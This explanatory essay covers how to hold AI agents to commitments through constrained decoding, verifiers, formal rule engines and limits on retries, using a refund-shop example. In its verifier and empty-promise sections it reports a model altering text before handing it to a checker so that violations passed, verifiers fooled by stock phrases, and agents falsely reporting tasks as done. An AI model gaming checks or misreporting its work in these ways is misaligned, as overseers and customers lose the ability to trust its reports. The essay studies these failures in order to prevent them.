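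## Blocking forbidden outputs during generation

Constrained generation sets the probability of every token that would break a formal rule to exactly zero. It is the only way of adjusting generation that completely rules out a defined set of outputs, and it works even when the model strongly prefers a forbidden one. The guarantee covers only the form of a finished output. For example, a rule can fix a refund at $80, but it can't establish whether the customer returned the jacket on time. Blocking a forbidden output can also push the model to a permitted one that still breaks the commitment.

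### How masking works

For a payment instruction, the rule is usually a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the values each field may hold. Software compiles the schema into a checker that reads partial text and determines what can come next. The checker only has to track its position in a simple pattern, but if the rules allow nesting, such as matching brackets, it also keeps a stack of the brackets still open.

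At each step, the model computes its logits as usual. The checker then tests whether the text so far, plus a candidate token, could still grow into a valid text. If it couldn't, the software sets that token's logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. An allowed token v, which had probability p(v), now has

q(v) = p(v) / (total probability of all allowed tokens)

and the system draws one token from these rescaled probabilities. It allows the token that ends the text only when the text is already valid.

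Suppose the rule requires an amount of 80. The agent has misread the returns policy and is about to fill in the amount.

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "74" | 95% | 0% |
| "80" | 4% | 80% |
| "8" | 1% | 20% |

The mask keeps the token "8" because a "0" can follow it. Once the text reads "80", the mask removes every further digit, because an extra zero would turn the refund into $800.

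The agent therefore pays the right amount, although greedy decoding, voting and top-p or top-k cut-offs would all have favoured $74. Rounding errors in the logits can't make "74" possible again, because a small shift leaves a logit of minus infinity unchanged.

How a developer writes the rules can affect the speed. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two sets of rules that permit the same texts always produce the same masks. But they also give two such sets for which software that records every possible way to parse the text does constant work per token with one, and work that grows with the square of the text's length with the other.

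### What the guarantee assumes

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a checker sound if every partial text it accepts can still become a valid text, and complete if it accepts every partial text that can. An unsound checker lets the model write partial text that no continuation can make valid, while an incomplete one blocks some valid outputs.

The whole system is also called sound if every output it returns satisfies the rule, and complete if every valid output has a nonzero probability of being returned. Nagy and colleagues show that a system with an unsound checker is still sound if it correctly tests the finished text before returning it. Greedy decoding usually makes the system incomplete because it follows a single path.

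Alpay and Senturk prove that every text the system finishes satisfies the rule. For this to ensure that the agent keeps a commitment, the rule has to express what the agent promised. A schema that accepts any number as the amount will accept 74 even if the agent promised a different amount. The checker also has to apply the rule correctly, and the model has to finish the text, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

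The mask must also cover every output in which the agent could break the commitment. If the schema applies to the payment instruction but not to the accompanying message, the agent can pay $80 and tell the customer to expect $74.

### Schemas for text and tool calls

Companies commonly use masking to produce JSON, a text format made of named fields, and to fill in tool calls. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as widely deployed in commercial services and central to tool calling, and cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's structured output features as examples. A company that runs its own model can use open-source masking tools such as XGrammar and Outlines, which work with the SGLang server.

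A schema for a tool call can restrict the agent to an existing tool, require every field and limit each field to a list of values. To hold the agent to the $80 refund it promised this customer, the schema for that refund must list 80 as the only permitted amount. A program therefore has to save the amount when the agent makes the promise and build the schema from it later. But that program could fill in the amount itself.

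A shop that rents a model should check which parts of a schema the supplier enforces during generation. If the supplier enforces a field's type but not its permitted values, an amount will always be a number but may not be a permitted one. The shop also needs to know how to tell from a reply that the output was cut short, because the guarantee doesn't cover an unfinished instruction.

### How masking distorts the remaining choices

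A mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not how likely the model is to produce a valid text after that token. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences with five-digit strings of zeros and ones. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. The model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for each digit, so all 17 are equally likely. If the system kept the model's relative probabilities among valid strings, it would return 00000 once in 17 attempts on average.

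With masking, the model returns 00000 half the time. Either digit can start a valid string, so the mask leaves the probability of each at 1/2. If the first digit is 0, the mask forces the other four to be 0 as well.

In the shop, this distortion could cause a breach. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 90% to "refund_card", a tool that the shop has retired, 9.9% to its replacement, "send_payment", and 0.1% to "refund_denied". The mask allows the opening "refund_" because "refund_denied" starts that way, so the agent chooses it 90.1% of the time. The mask then blocks "card", which leaves only "denied". The agent therefore denies the refund about nine times out of ten, although it gave "send_payment" 99 times the probability of "refund_denied".

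*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, using total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. For JSON rules that allowed between 3 and 24 texts, the distance between the distribution from masked generation and the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts was 0.17 to 0.68. For nested brackets, it reached 0.996.

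### The exact correction and its cost

The correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish a valid text without any mask:

corrected probability of v = p(v) × h(v) / (sum of p(w) × h(w) over all allowed tokens w)

Here h(v) is the chance that the finished output will be valid if the model chooses v. If the first digit is 0, the next four must also be 0, and the model has a 1/16 chance of producing them. If the first digit is 1, any digits can follow.

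| First digit | Model's probability | Chance of future validity | With masking | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 |

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking needs no correction at a given step if and only if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a valid output.

Calculating this chance means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and there may be too many to add. Nie and colleagues prove that for general rules with nesting, the exact calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast method. This holds even for a model that draws every token from the same fixed probabilities.

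When a rule allows few texts, a system can score them all. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON rules with up to 2,000 valid texts and removed the distortion almost completely. A method that looked only one token ahead needed less computation and reduced the distortion on nested brackets by 14%, but it could increase the distortion on JSON. A shop whose agent chooses among three or four tools could have the system score every option.

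Even a perfect correction only restores the model's original relative probabilities for valid outputs. It would stop the mask from turning a payment into a denial, but if the agent has misread the policy and already gives "refund_denied" the higher probability, the corrected system will still usually deny the refund.

### Going back after a dead end

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that backtracks and tries again when a half-written name cannot become a valid one. In one example, a model had to call a function that computes the rank of a matrix. Its first choice, "matrix_rank", no longer existed in the software version in use. Its second choice, "linalg.matrix_rank", was correct and had a probability of 19.21%. Masking instead produced "matrix_power", which does something else, 57.70% of the time, although the model had given it a probability of only 0.20%.

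AdapTrack lets the model write "matrix_" and then finds that 99.59% of the probability for the next token is on "rank", which the rule forbids. It recalculates the probability of the opening "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps the opening with a probability of about 0.9%, the ratio of the new probability to the old, and otherwise goes back and picks another opening. The researchers prove that this preserves the ratios between the model's own probabilities for the outputs explored so far.

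AdapTrack was tested on calls to functions whose names had changed between software versions, and scored by how often the model's greedy answer exactly matched the right name. On 419 constructed tasks, AdapTrack raised one model's score from 10.98% with masking to 50.60%. On 1,000 examples from real code, another model's score rose from 29.80% to 41.40%. On the constructed tasks, AdapTrack called the model 20% to 60% more often than masking did, on average.

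The gains were smaller on general programming tasks, and an imperfect checker sometimes reduced the number of tasks solved. On one benchmark, the model StarCoder2 solved 56.67% of tasks without a mask, 52.05% with one and 54.36% with AdapTrack. The researchers attribute the drop to the checker's limitations, which caused it to reject some correct programs.

### Writing a draft first

Masking can also force a model into an unnatural opening. A model that would normally begin with "Ok" may give a tiny probability to the opening brace that JSON requires, and it must then generate the rest of its output from that unlikely start. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, the masked model was asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. It returned valid JSON with the answer 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

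In the remedy, draft-conditioned decoding, the model first writes a draft without the mask. It then reads the draft and writes the final output under the mask, so any output it finishes is still certain to follow the rule. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 competition mathematics problems. In the first column, the prompt described the required format but no mask enforced it.

| Model | Format described, no mask | Mask | Draft, then mask |
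|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 8B | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The mask lowered scores by 9 to 28 percentage points, and the draft recovered between a third and nearly all of that loss. On easier school mathematics problems, the draft raised the smallest model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest model's from 86.4% to 95.2%.

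Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to the rescaling of probabilities. Another likely cause is that an answer-only format leaves the model nowhere to write out its working, which a draft provides. Under either explanation, the refund agent should reason freely about the policy and the order before it fills in the payment instruction. However, the mask can't ensure that the final instruction agrees with the draft, so the agent could still conclude "pay $80" in its draft and then issue a denial that the mask allows.

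### Learning the correction in advance

Backtracking and drafting add work to every request. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, once for each set of rules, to estimate the chance that the finished text will be valid. They let the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask and record which texts are valid, along with the checker's position in the rule at every token. The small model learns to make its estimate from that position and the candidate token. During generation, the system multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate.

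On 14 sets of rules for formulas about binary numbers, this method brought the output four to five times closer to the model's own preferences than masking did, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The simpler of two versions took 2.52 seconds per output, versus 2.97 for masking, probably because it produced shorter texts. On four database queries, it came closer than masking on three and did worse on the fourth. The tests used only one model, Mistral 7B, and did not measure whether the outputs were correct.

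Developers can also train the language model to produce better outputs under the rule. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) generates several valid outputs for each input and uses a frozen copy of the model to score them on two measures: how likely the output is given the input, and how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output. Training then favours outputs that score well on both. On three tasks, including labelling research papers by subject, this improved task performance by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding with a mask, with no extra computation during generation. Training on only one of the scores could leave the model worse than it was before.

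### Which commitments can be written as rules

A mask works on text, so it suits commitments that depend on the form of the text.

| Commitment | What a rule can enforce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund exactly $80 | The amount field contains 80 | The agent pays on the wrong order, or doesn't pay |
| Never disclose the card number | No long run of digits in a message | The agent spells the digits out in words |
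| Pay within three days | The output can't end before a payment call | Nothing starts the agent before the deadline |
| Never suggest that the refund is in doubt | No phrase from a fixed list | The agent uses other words |

Prohibitions on the form of an output are the easiest to write. A rule can block a tool, cap an amount or ban a specific string, and the mask then enforces it at every generation step.

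Duties to act are harder to enforce with a mask. A mask can prevent the agent from finishing before it has called the payment tool, but another program has to start the agent on Thursday when the jacket arrives. Even then, the agent might never call the tool, because it might keep writing until it reaches the token limit.

The mask cannot check whether a promise's condition has been met, because that depends on facts outside the text. If the schema includes a field for whether the jacket arrived by Friday, the mask can limit the field to "true" or "false" but cannot determine which is right. A program could read the date from the returns record and load the schema for an $80 payment only if the date qualifies. The guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the warehouse's record.

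Blocking outputs mostly fails to enforce commitments about meaning, because the same thing can be said in many ways. A rule might bar "we may refuse your refund", but the agent could write that the money "depends on a further review". A longer list of banned phrases catches more of these paraphrases but also blocks harmless sentences. A shop can turn a commitment about meaning into one about form by letting the agent send only approved messages, but the agent then can't answer unexpected questions.

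### Rules about what a program does

Meaning is easier to control in programming languages because their definitions specify what each expression does. Nagy and colleagues give the example of asking a model for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. If the model has written "1+2", their system blocks a plus sign, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another 2, because the text could still become "1+221". To decide whether to allow a symbol, the system represents all the programs that could begin with the resulting text, removes those that break the rule and checks whether any remain.

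They applied the method to two kinds of rule. One required the model to rewrite a short program without changing its result. The other required TypeScript programs to be type-safe, which excludes mistakes such as using text as a number. Each of three small models had 50 attempts at the first task and 360 at the second.

| Model | Same result, no rule | Same result, with rule | Compiles, no rule | Compiles, with rule |
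|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 214 of 360 | 274 of 360 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 13 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 308 of 360 | 339 of 360 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 13 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 259 of 360 | 319 of 360 |

The rules have limits. The first rule accepts only rewrites that follow from a supplied list, such as swapping the two sides of an addition, because no program can decide in general whether two programs always give the same result. For type safety, no checker can be both sound and complete, so the researchers chose one that never blocks a well-typed program but sometimes lets the model reach a dead end. Even a program that compiles may not do what the user asked.

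Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, obtained a stronger guarantee by restricting the programming language. They wanted a model to invent abilities for characters while a video game was running, when no programmer could fix a faulty script. They removed features that can cause crashes, such as references to missing objects and functions that call themselves, and limited how often a loop can repeat. They then proved that every script the model finishes will run without errors in their game and eventually stop.

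In 80 trials, the masked system failed only when the model didn't finish a script. Unmasked models typically failed because they used nonexistent variables or made syntax errors. But the unmasked Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 38 outputs that another model rated 90 or higher out of 100 for quality, while the masked system, which used a smaller model, produced 33. Both had a chance to correct their errors.

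The shop can shrink its agent's language in the same way. It could replace a payment tool that accepts any amount and account with one that accepts only an order number and looks up the promised sum and the customer's account itself. The agent then cannot express a $74 refund. It could still give the wrong order number, unless the schema limits that field to orders with a refund due to this customer.

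### Outputs that never finish

Every failure of the game system came from endless repetition, which the researchers stopped at 1,500 tokens. When a model gets a detail slightly wrong early on, the rule can block the natural continuation, and the model may fill the space with whatever is still allowed. Nagy and colleagues saw models add useless blank space or comments. In one program, written with only the syntax enforced, a model declared a value constant and later changed it. The type-safety rule would have allowed the declaration but blocked the change, leaving the model with a plan it couldn't carry out. In the worst cases, models wrote arithmetic so deeply nested that the checker ran out of time.

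A token limit stops the repetition but leaves incomplete text, such as a payment instruction with no amount. The receiving program should refuse to act on it, and the refund then remains unpaid until a retry succeeds or a staff member steps in.

For short outputs, the shop can prevent this by writing a rule that limits the output's length. Suppose the longest valid payment instruction has 60 characters. Each token adds at least one character, so with a sound checker the model must end the text after at most 60 tokens. The rule has to exclude optional blank space, which would otherwise let the model continue indefinitely. A length limit doesn't suit long programs or open conversation, where any limit tight enough to prevent repetition could also cut off good outputs.

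### Valid outputs with false content

A finished output can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. In an illustration from Tuccio and colleagues, a model would have described something as "great" or "huge", but the rule allowed neither word. It chose "real" from the words that were left, and the most likely valid continuation was then "disaster", which reversed the meaning.

Loose rules can also accept text that their writers did not anticipate. When Nagy and colleagues enforced only the syntax of their small programming language, one model began its answer with an English sentence introducing a rewritten program. The checker accepted the sentence because a row of words in that language counts as a series of function calls. The stricter rule about results blocked it because it used names that weren't in the original program.

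The most damaging case in the shop would be a status field that accepts "paid" or "pending", because the agent could write "paid" without having sent any money. The customer would then receive a confirmation that fits the schema but is false. The shop can avoid this by leaving the field out of the agent's schema and having a program fill it in from the bank's response.

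## Checking outputs before they take effect

A payment instruction moves no money until the payment system acts on it, so the shop can have a verifier, either a program or a second model, check each instruction first. A verifier that misses one breach in 20 can cut wrong refunds from one in 50 to about one in 950. Repeated attempts can undo much of this protection, and if the verifier rejects a refund, the customer still hasn't been paid.

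### The checking loop

The agent writes a draft, and the shop's software holds it until the verifier accepts or rejects it. If the verifier accepts the draft, the software releases it. If not, the software can have the agent write a new draft or revise the old one, decline the request, or pass the case to staff. The software has to hold messages as well as payments, so the customer can't watch a reply appear word by word.

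*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to retry. A program identifies the error, such as a misspelled field or a forbidden action, and sends the draft back to the model with a description of it. The program allows a fixed number of attempts, stops early if the model repeats itself, and can then pass the case to a person or a stronger model. Describing the error matters most with greedy decoding, because the model will usually repeat its mistake if the prompt is unchanged.

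If the connection drops after the agent calls the payment tool but before the bank replies, a second call might pay the customer twice, but doing nothing might leave them unpaid. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests software that checks whether the action went through and, if it didn't, retries once. The shop needs a check like this in addition to its verifier, because the verifier approves the instruction before the bank acts on it.

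### How many breaches get through

A false acceptance occurs when the verifier passes a draft that breaches the commitment, and a false alarm when it rejects a draft that keeps it. Let b be the share of drafts that are breaches, a the share of breaches that the verifier accepts, and f the share of correct drafts that it rejects. Then

breach rate among accepted drafts = b × a / (b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

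Suppose 2% of the agent's drafts are breaches, and the verifier has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 3%. Out of 100,000 drafts:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 98,000 correct drafts | 95,060 | 2,940 |
| 2,000 breaches | 100 | 1,900 |

The shop releases 95,160 drafts, of which 100, or about one in 950, are breaches. About 60% of the rejected drafts are correct, even though false alarms are rare, because the agent produces far more correct drafts than wrong ones.

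With the same agent and false-alarm rate, the shop would meet its target of one breach in 100,000 refunds only if the verifier missed at most about one in every 2,100 breaches.

### Fixed programs

For a payment, the verifier can be an ordinary program that compares the amount with the stored promise and looks up the return date. It can check facts outside the text, which a rule enforced during generation can't do alone. It also always gives the same result for the same data, so its errors come from its rules or its records.

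Those errors can go unnoticed even in published software. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the grading programs for 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and excluded 45 because of defects. In 35 of these, the program counted skipped tests as passes.

They then asked 19 models to write verifiers for the remaining 222 tasks and ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden test cases. GPT-6 Astra did best overall. Its verifiers rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

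Most of the wrongly rejected solutions in the analysed records came from programs that rejected every solution to a given task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of allowed tools for an agent left out a harmless query about past disputes. All nine valid test solutions included that query, so the program rejected them all. The model's own tests did not reveal the problem because its sample solution also left out the query, and the model never confirmed that any complete solution would pass. A shop should therefore test its verifier on correct refunds as well as wrong ones, including correct refunds that the agent reaches by an unusual route.

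The program must also receive the agent's actual output. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to hand each text to a checking program. In 23 cases it changed the text first, and the altered version passed although the original broke the instruction. The shop can avoid this by having the program read the payment instruction directly.

### Rule engines with formal proofs

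A rule engine applies a written policy to every action the agent proposes, and its designers can prove that it applies the policy correctly. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes one built in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The engine allows a tool call if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds and no rule forbids it. If the engine can't read the data it needs, it rejects the call. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange, or by allowing an order to be changed only once.

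The researchers proved that every call the engine allows satisfies the formal policy. They tested it with five Qwen models on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the engine and none with it. Average task success fell from 72.7% without the engine to 68.9% when it only refused calls, and to 70.9% when the refusal also identified the rule that had failed. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be due to chance.

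Even with the engine, a model acting as judge found violations of the benchmark's written policy in 5.6% to 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without it. The proof covers only the 45 rules the researchers formalised, and it assumes that the records are accurate and that every important call goes through the engine. The judge's figures are rough because it was one of the five models tested and also graded its own conversations.

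A strict engine can also prevent an agent from doing its job. In a separate test with hostile instructions, the engine cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had allowed the agents to read records but not change them, so the shop's agent could never send a refund.

Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a permitted call close to the rejected one. Of 252 recorded calls rejected for a wrong value, Lean repaired 88, typically in two milliseconds, and proved that the policy allows each repaired call. In the shop, a search like this might change $74 to $80. The running engine doesn't yet use this search.

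Formal rules offer less protection for messages, because a logically correct statement can still mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) points out that people routinely infer more than a sentence strictly implies. If the shop will refund $80, then "we will refund $80 or send you a voucher" is true in formal logic, but the customer will think the refund is uncertain. The paper recommends using a language model to look for such misunderstandings, since these models tend to draw the same inferences as people do.

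### Models as verifiers

A model can judge free text that no fixed rule covers, but its verdicts are uncertain. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) allows a model to translate a problem into formal language, as long as a sound program makes the final check. It argues that the guarantee becomes only probabilistic when a model gives the verdict itself.

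*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compiles error rates for such verifiers on mathematics. One language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained specifically to score answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table applies these rates to an agent whose drafts breach a commitment 2% of the time.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False alarms | Breaches among accepted drafts |
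|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's example | 5% | 3% | 1 in 950 |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 32.6% | 1 in 610 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Language model on mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1 in 120 |

The measurements come from different tasks, so the last column is only illustrative. Still, it shows that a verifier that looks strict because it rejects many drafts can let through more breaches than one that rejects few.

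Some model verifiers are also easy to fool. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3-70B accepted answers consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and the newer GPT-o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. An agent that learned which phrases its verifier accepts could pass the check without keeping its commitment.

### Splitting a policy into small questions

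Asking a model narrow questions and letting a program draw the conclusion can make the model's verdicts more consistent. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) does this to check confidentiality agreements against a company's guidelines. The system turns each guideline into a logical formula made of simple statements, and each statement into a true-or-false question. For a guideline on how quickly a party must confirm spoken information in writing, the model reads the relevant clause and answers whether it covers spoken information and whether the deadline is ten days or less. A program called a solver then applies the formula to the answers.

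The researchers tested the system on 95 guidelines and five contracts, a total of 475 decisions for which the company's legal team had verified the answers. With GPT-4.1, the system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% when the same model judged compliance directly. Accuracy alone is a weak test because always answering "compliant" would have scored 86.5%. On the F1 score for violations, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations found, the system reached 73.7%, while the best of four ordinary prompts reached 42.9%.

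They also ran every decision ten times at temperature zero. The system was right on all ten runs for 92.1% of decisions, only 1.3 points below its single-run accuracy. The four ordinary prompts lost between 6.8 and 8.9 points. Putting a clarified version of the guideline into the prompt raised accuracy to 84.4%, but that prompt still lost 5.1 points over ten runs. The solver therefore seems to account for much of the added stability.

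Stable answers were not always correct. Ten runs gave identical answers for 97.0% of decisions but correct ones for only 92.1%, so the system was wrong every time on about 4.9%. Depending on the contract, it found between 66.0% and 96.2% of the violations. The lowest figure comes from a contract with only five violations, where one miss makes a large difference.

The shop could check its agent's messages the way Malik and colleagues reviewed contracts. A model would answer three questions about each message: does it promise a refund, does it name an amount, and does it add a condition? A program would then compare the answers with the stored promise. The model could still fail to identify "once the courier confirms" as a condition, but staff could see which answer was wrong and revise that question.

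### Retrying until something passes

If every draft has the same 2% chance of being a breach, the shop can safely replace each rejected draft with a new one. About one accepted draft in 950 will be a breach, however many attempts the shop allows.

Retries are dangerous when some prompts always lead to a breach. Suppose the agent always pays the wrong amount when a customer mentions a gift card, and the verifier has a separate 5% chance of accepting each wrong draft. The chance that at least one of ten drafts gets through is

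1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The table compares an agent that has the same 2% risk on every prompt with an agent that fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others.

| Attempts allowed | Breaches released, same risk everywhere | Breaches released, certain failure on 2% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 950 |
| 2 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 345 |
| 10 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 123 |

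With no limit on retries, every wrong refund would eventually pass, and one payment in 50 would be wrong, as if the shop had no verifier. Retrying can't get a mistake through if the verifier rejects it every time, but the shop usually doesn't know which mistakes those are, so a low limit is safer.

Rao, Yu and colleagues observed this effect on mathematics problems (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026). They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier had accepted at least one answer and rejected at least one, then had human experts recheck the accepted answers.

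| Attempts needed | Accepted answers that experts judged faulty |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% |
| 3 to 4 | 35.0% |
| 5 to 8 | 49.0% |

Some of these answers may have the right result despite bad reasoning. That would matter less for a refund than for training a model, which was the researchers' main concern. Two models that rechecked the answers found far fewer faults than the experts did. In the group that needed the most attempts, the models marked 24.4% and 12.6% of answers as faulty, while the experts marked 49.0%.

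An earlier study of programming tasks, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), also assigned a penalty to faulty programs that pass their tests. The benefit of more attempts soon shrank and then became negative. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. A shop can therefore treat repeated rejections as a warning and have staff handle the refund after two or three rejected attempts.

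### Adding a second checker

The shop might require approval from two verifiers for every draft. The benefit depends on how many of the breaches that one verifier misses also get past the other. In this table, each verifier has the same error rates as before, and their false alarms are independent.

| Breaches missed by the first that the second also misses | Breaches among accepted drafts |
|---|---|
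| 5%, if their errors are independent | 1 in 18,400 |
| 40% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 100% | 1 in 920 |

If both miss the same breaches, the second verifier makes the rate slightly worse, because it removes some correct drafts and no wrong ones.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains why adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. The errors that survive one check tend to be those that are hard for that kind of checker to detect, so the next check is less likely to catch them. If a checker can't detect some type of error at all, more copies of that checker won't catch it either.

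In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong and each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. Of the answers that pass five checks, 0.24% would be wrong if the checks were independent, compared with 4.7% if the correlation between checks were 0.3. These numbers come from a mathematical model that Han tested on artificial data, so they show how large the effect of correlation could be rather than how large it usually is. In another example, the checks also reject some correct answers. The share of accepted answers that are right peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after 20, because the extra checks remove correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

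To estimate this correlation for its own system, the shop could collect the agent's past mistakes and run the verifier twice on each. If the verifier accepts 5% of them on each run and its errors are independent, it should accept only 0.25% both times. Han stresses that the mistakes must be the agent's own, because a verifier may be good at catching other models' errors but poor at catching the agent's. He cites a study of 14 openly available models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

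*Verification Mirage* (2026) offers a way to test for such favouritism. Each model judges wrong answers from every model, including itself, without knowing which model wrote them. The analysis accounts for some judges being more lenient in general and some models making more convincing mistakes.

Having another model review outputs can help catch errors, though the evidence is limited. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from a more capable reviewer. A cheaper model from another company offered no advantage over the original one.

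Model judges share errors even in large panels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that their ten model judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. When checking a refund, a program that reads the bank's records would probably add more than another model that reads the same message, because the program uses different evidence.

### Promises that nothing could carry out

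The shop's agent could also promise something its software can't do. Tang and colleagues studied this failure in *Empty Commitments*. They gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder tomorrow morning or a call back from a colleague. The basic set-up had no tools, and the agent ran only when the user wrote. Other set-ups added a clock and document search, and then a scheduler, a memory or a way to send requests to human staff.

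A reply failed if it contained an impossible promise, a false report of completion, or a promise without the necessary tool call. Four openly available models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information about their limits, failed on 45.9% of requests. They made impossible promises in 37.2% of replies and falsely reported completion in another 8.7%. The best model failed on 35.5% of requests and the worst on 59.7%.

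OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed on only 4.4%. It usually said it couldn't do the task or explained how the user could. With a scheduler available, it sometimes promised a reminder without setting one, but in only 1.2% of the promises that needed a tool call.

The 45.9% figure depends on the choice of requests. Just over half of the requests came from templates, and the models failed on these more often than on the rest. In the same basic set-up, but averaged over a general assistant and a customer-support role, the models failed on 51.7% of template requests and 26.2% of those taken from voice-assistant commands.

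The researchers' checker splits the problem into parts, as PolicyGuard does. One model extracts every promise without seeing which tools the agent has. Fixed rules then compare each promise with the available tools and the calls the agent made, and a model answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply. The checker caught 92% of the failures that human labelers identified, a false acceptance rate of about 8%. The labelers agreed with 69% of its flags. Its false flags were most often honest refusals or questions that it mistook for empty promises. Even if the researchers discount the false flags and add nothing for missed failures, the four models' failure rate is at least 31.5%.

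That precision holds for a test sample in which failures were common. When the researchers ran the checker on chat logs from 2023 and 2024, people confirmed only 7 of the 49 flagged empty promises they reviewed. Real failures were much rarer in these logs, and the checker often flagged promises inside stories or letters that the user had asked for. A team that measures precision on a sample full of failures could face far more false alarms in daily use than that figure suggests.

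### Three ways to prevent empty promises

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the four smaller models. The simplest adds a few facts to the prompt, such as that the agent can't act between messages. The second is a stricter prompt that requires the agent to call the right tool immediately or say it can't help. The third runs the checker on every reply and has the model rewrite any reply the checker flags. The researchers also measured over-refusal, which is declining a request the agent could have carried out.

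| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Give strict instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Stating the facts helped when the agent had no tools but made almost no difference when it had a scheduler. Strict instructions prevented most failures without tools, but with a scheduler they more than doubled over-refusal, because models declined to set reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting left the fewest failures in both set-ups. It added only 0.8 points of over-refusal with a scheduler, but 5.0 points with a memory tool.

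The same checker selected the replies to rewrite and graded the results. Failures it misses don't appear in the last row, so the true failure rates after rewriting are probably higher.

Rewriting also changed only the text of the reply, not the tool calls, so it didn't carry out any promises. If the agent had promised a reminder without setting one, the new reply dropped the promise, but the user still had no reminder. If a refund hasn't been paid, a truthful message saying so lets the customer complain sooner, but the shop still owes the $80. The shop should instead send the case back so that the agent can make the payment, or have a program make it.

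### Declining with a statistical guarantee

An operator can have an agent act only when it is likely to be right. The operator gives each output a confidence score and collects past cases with known right answers. A statistical procedure then uses these cases to look for a cutoff score above which the error rate stays below a chosen target, with a stated level of confidence. The agent declines every case that scores below the cutoff.

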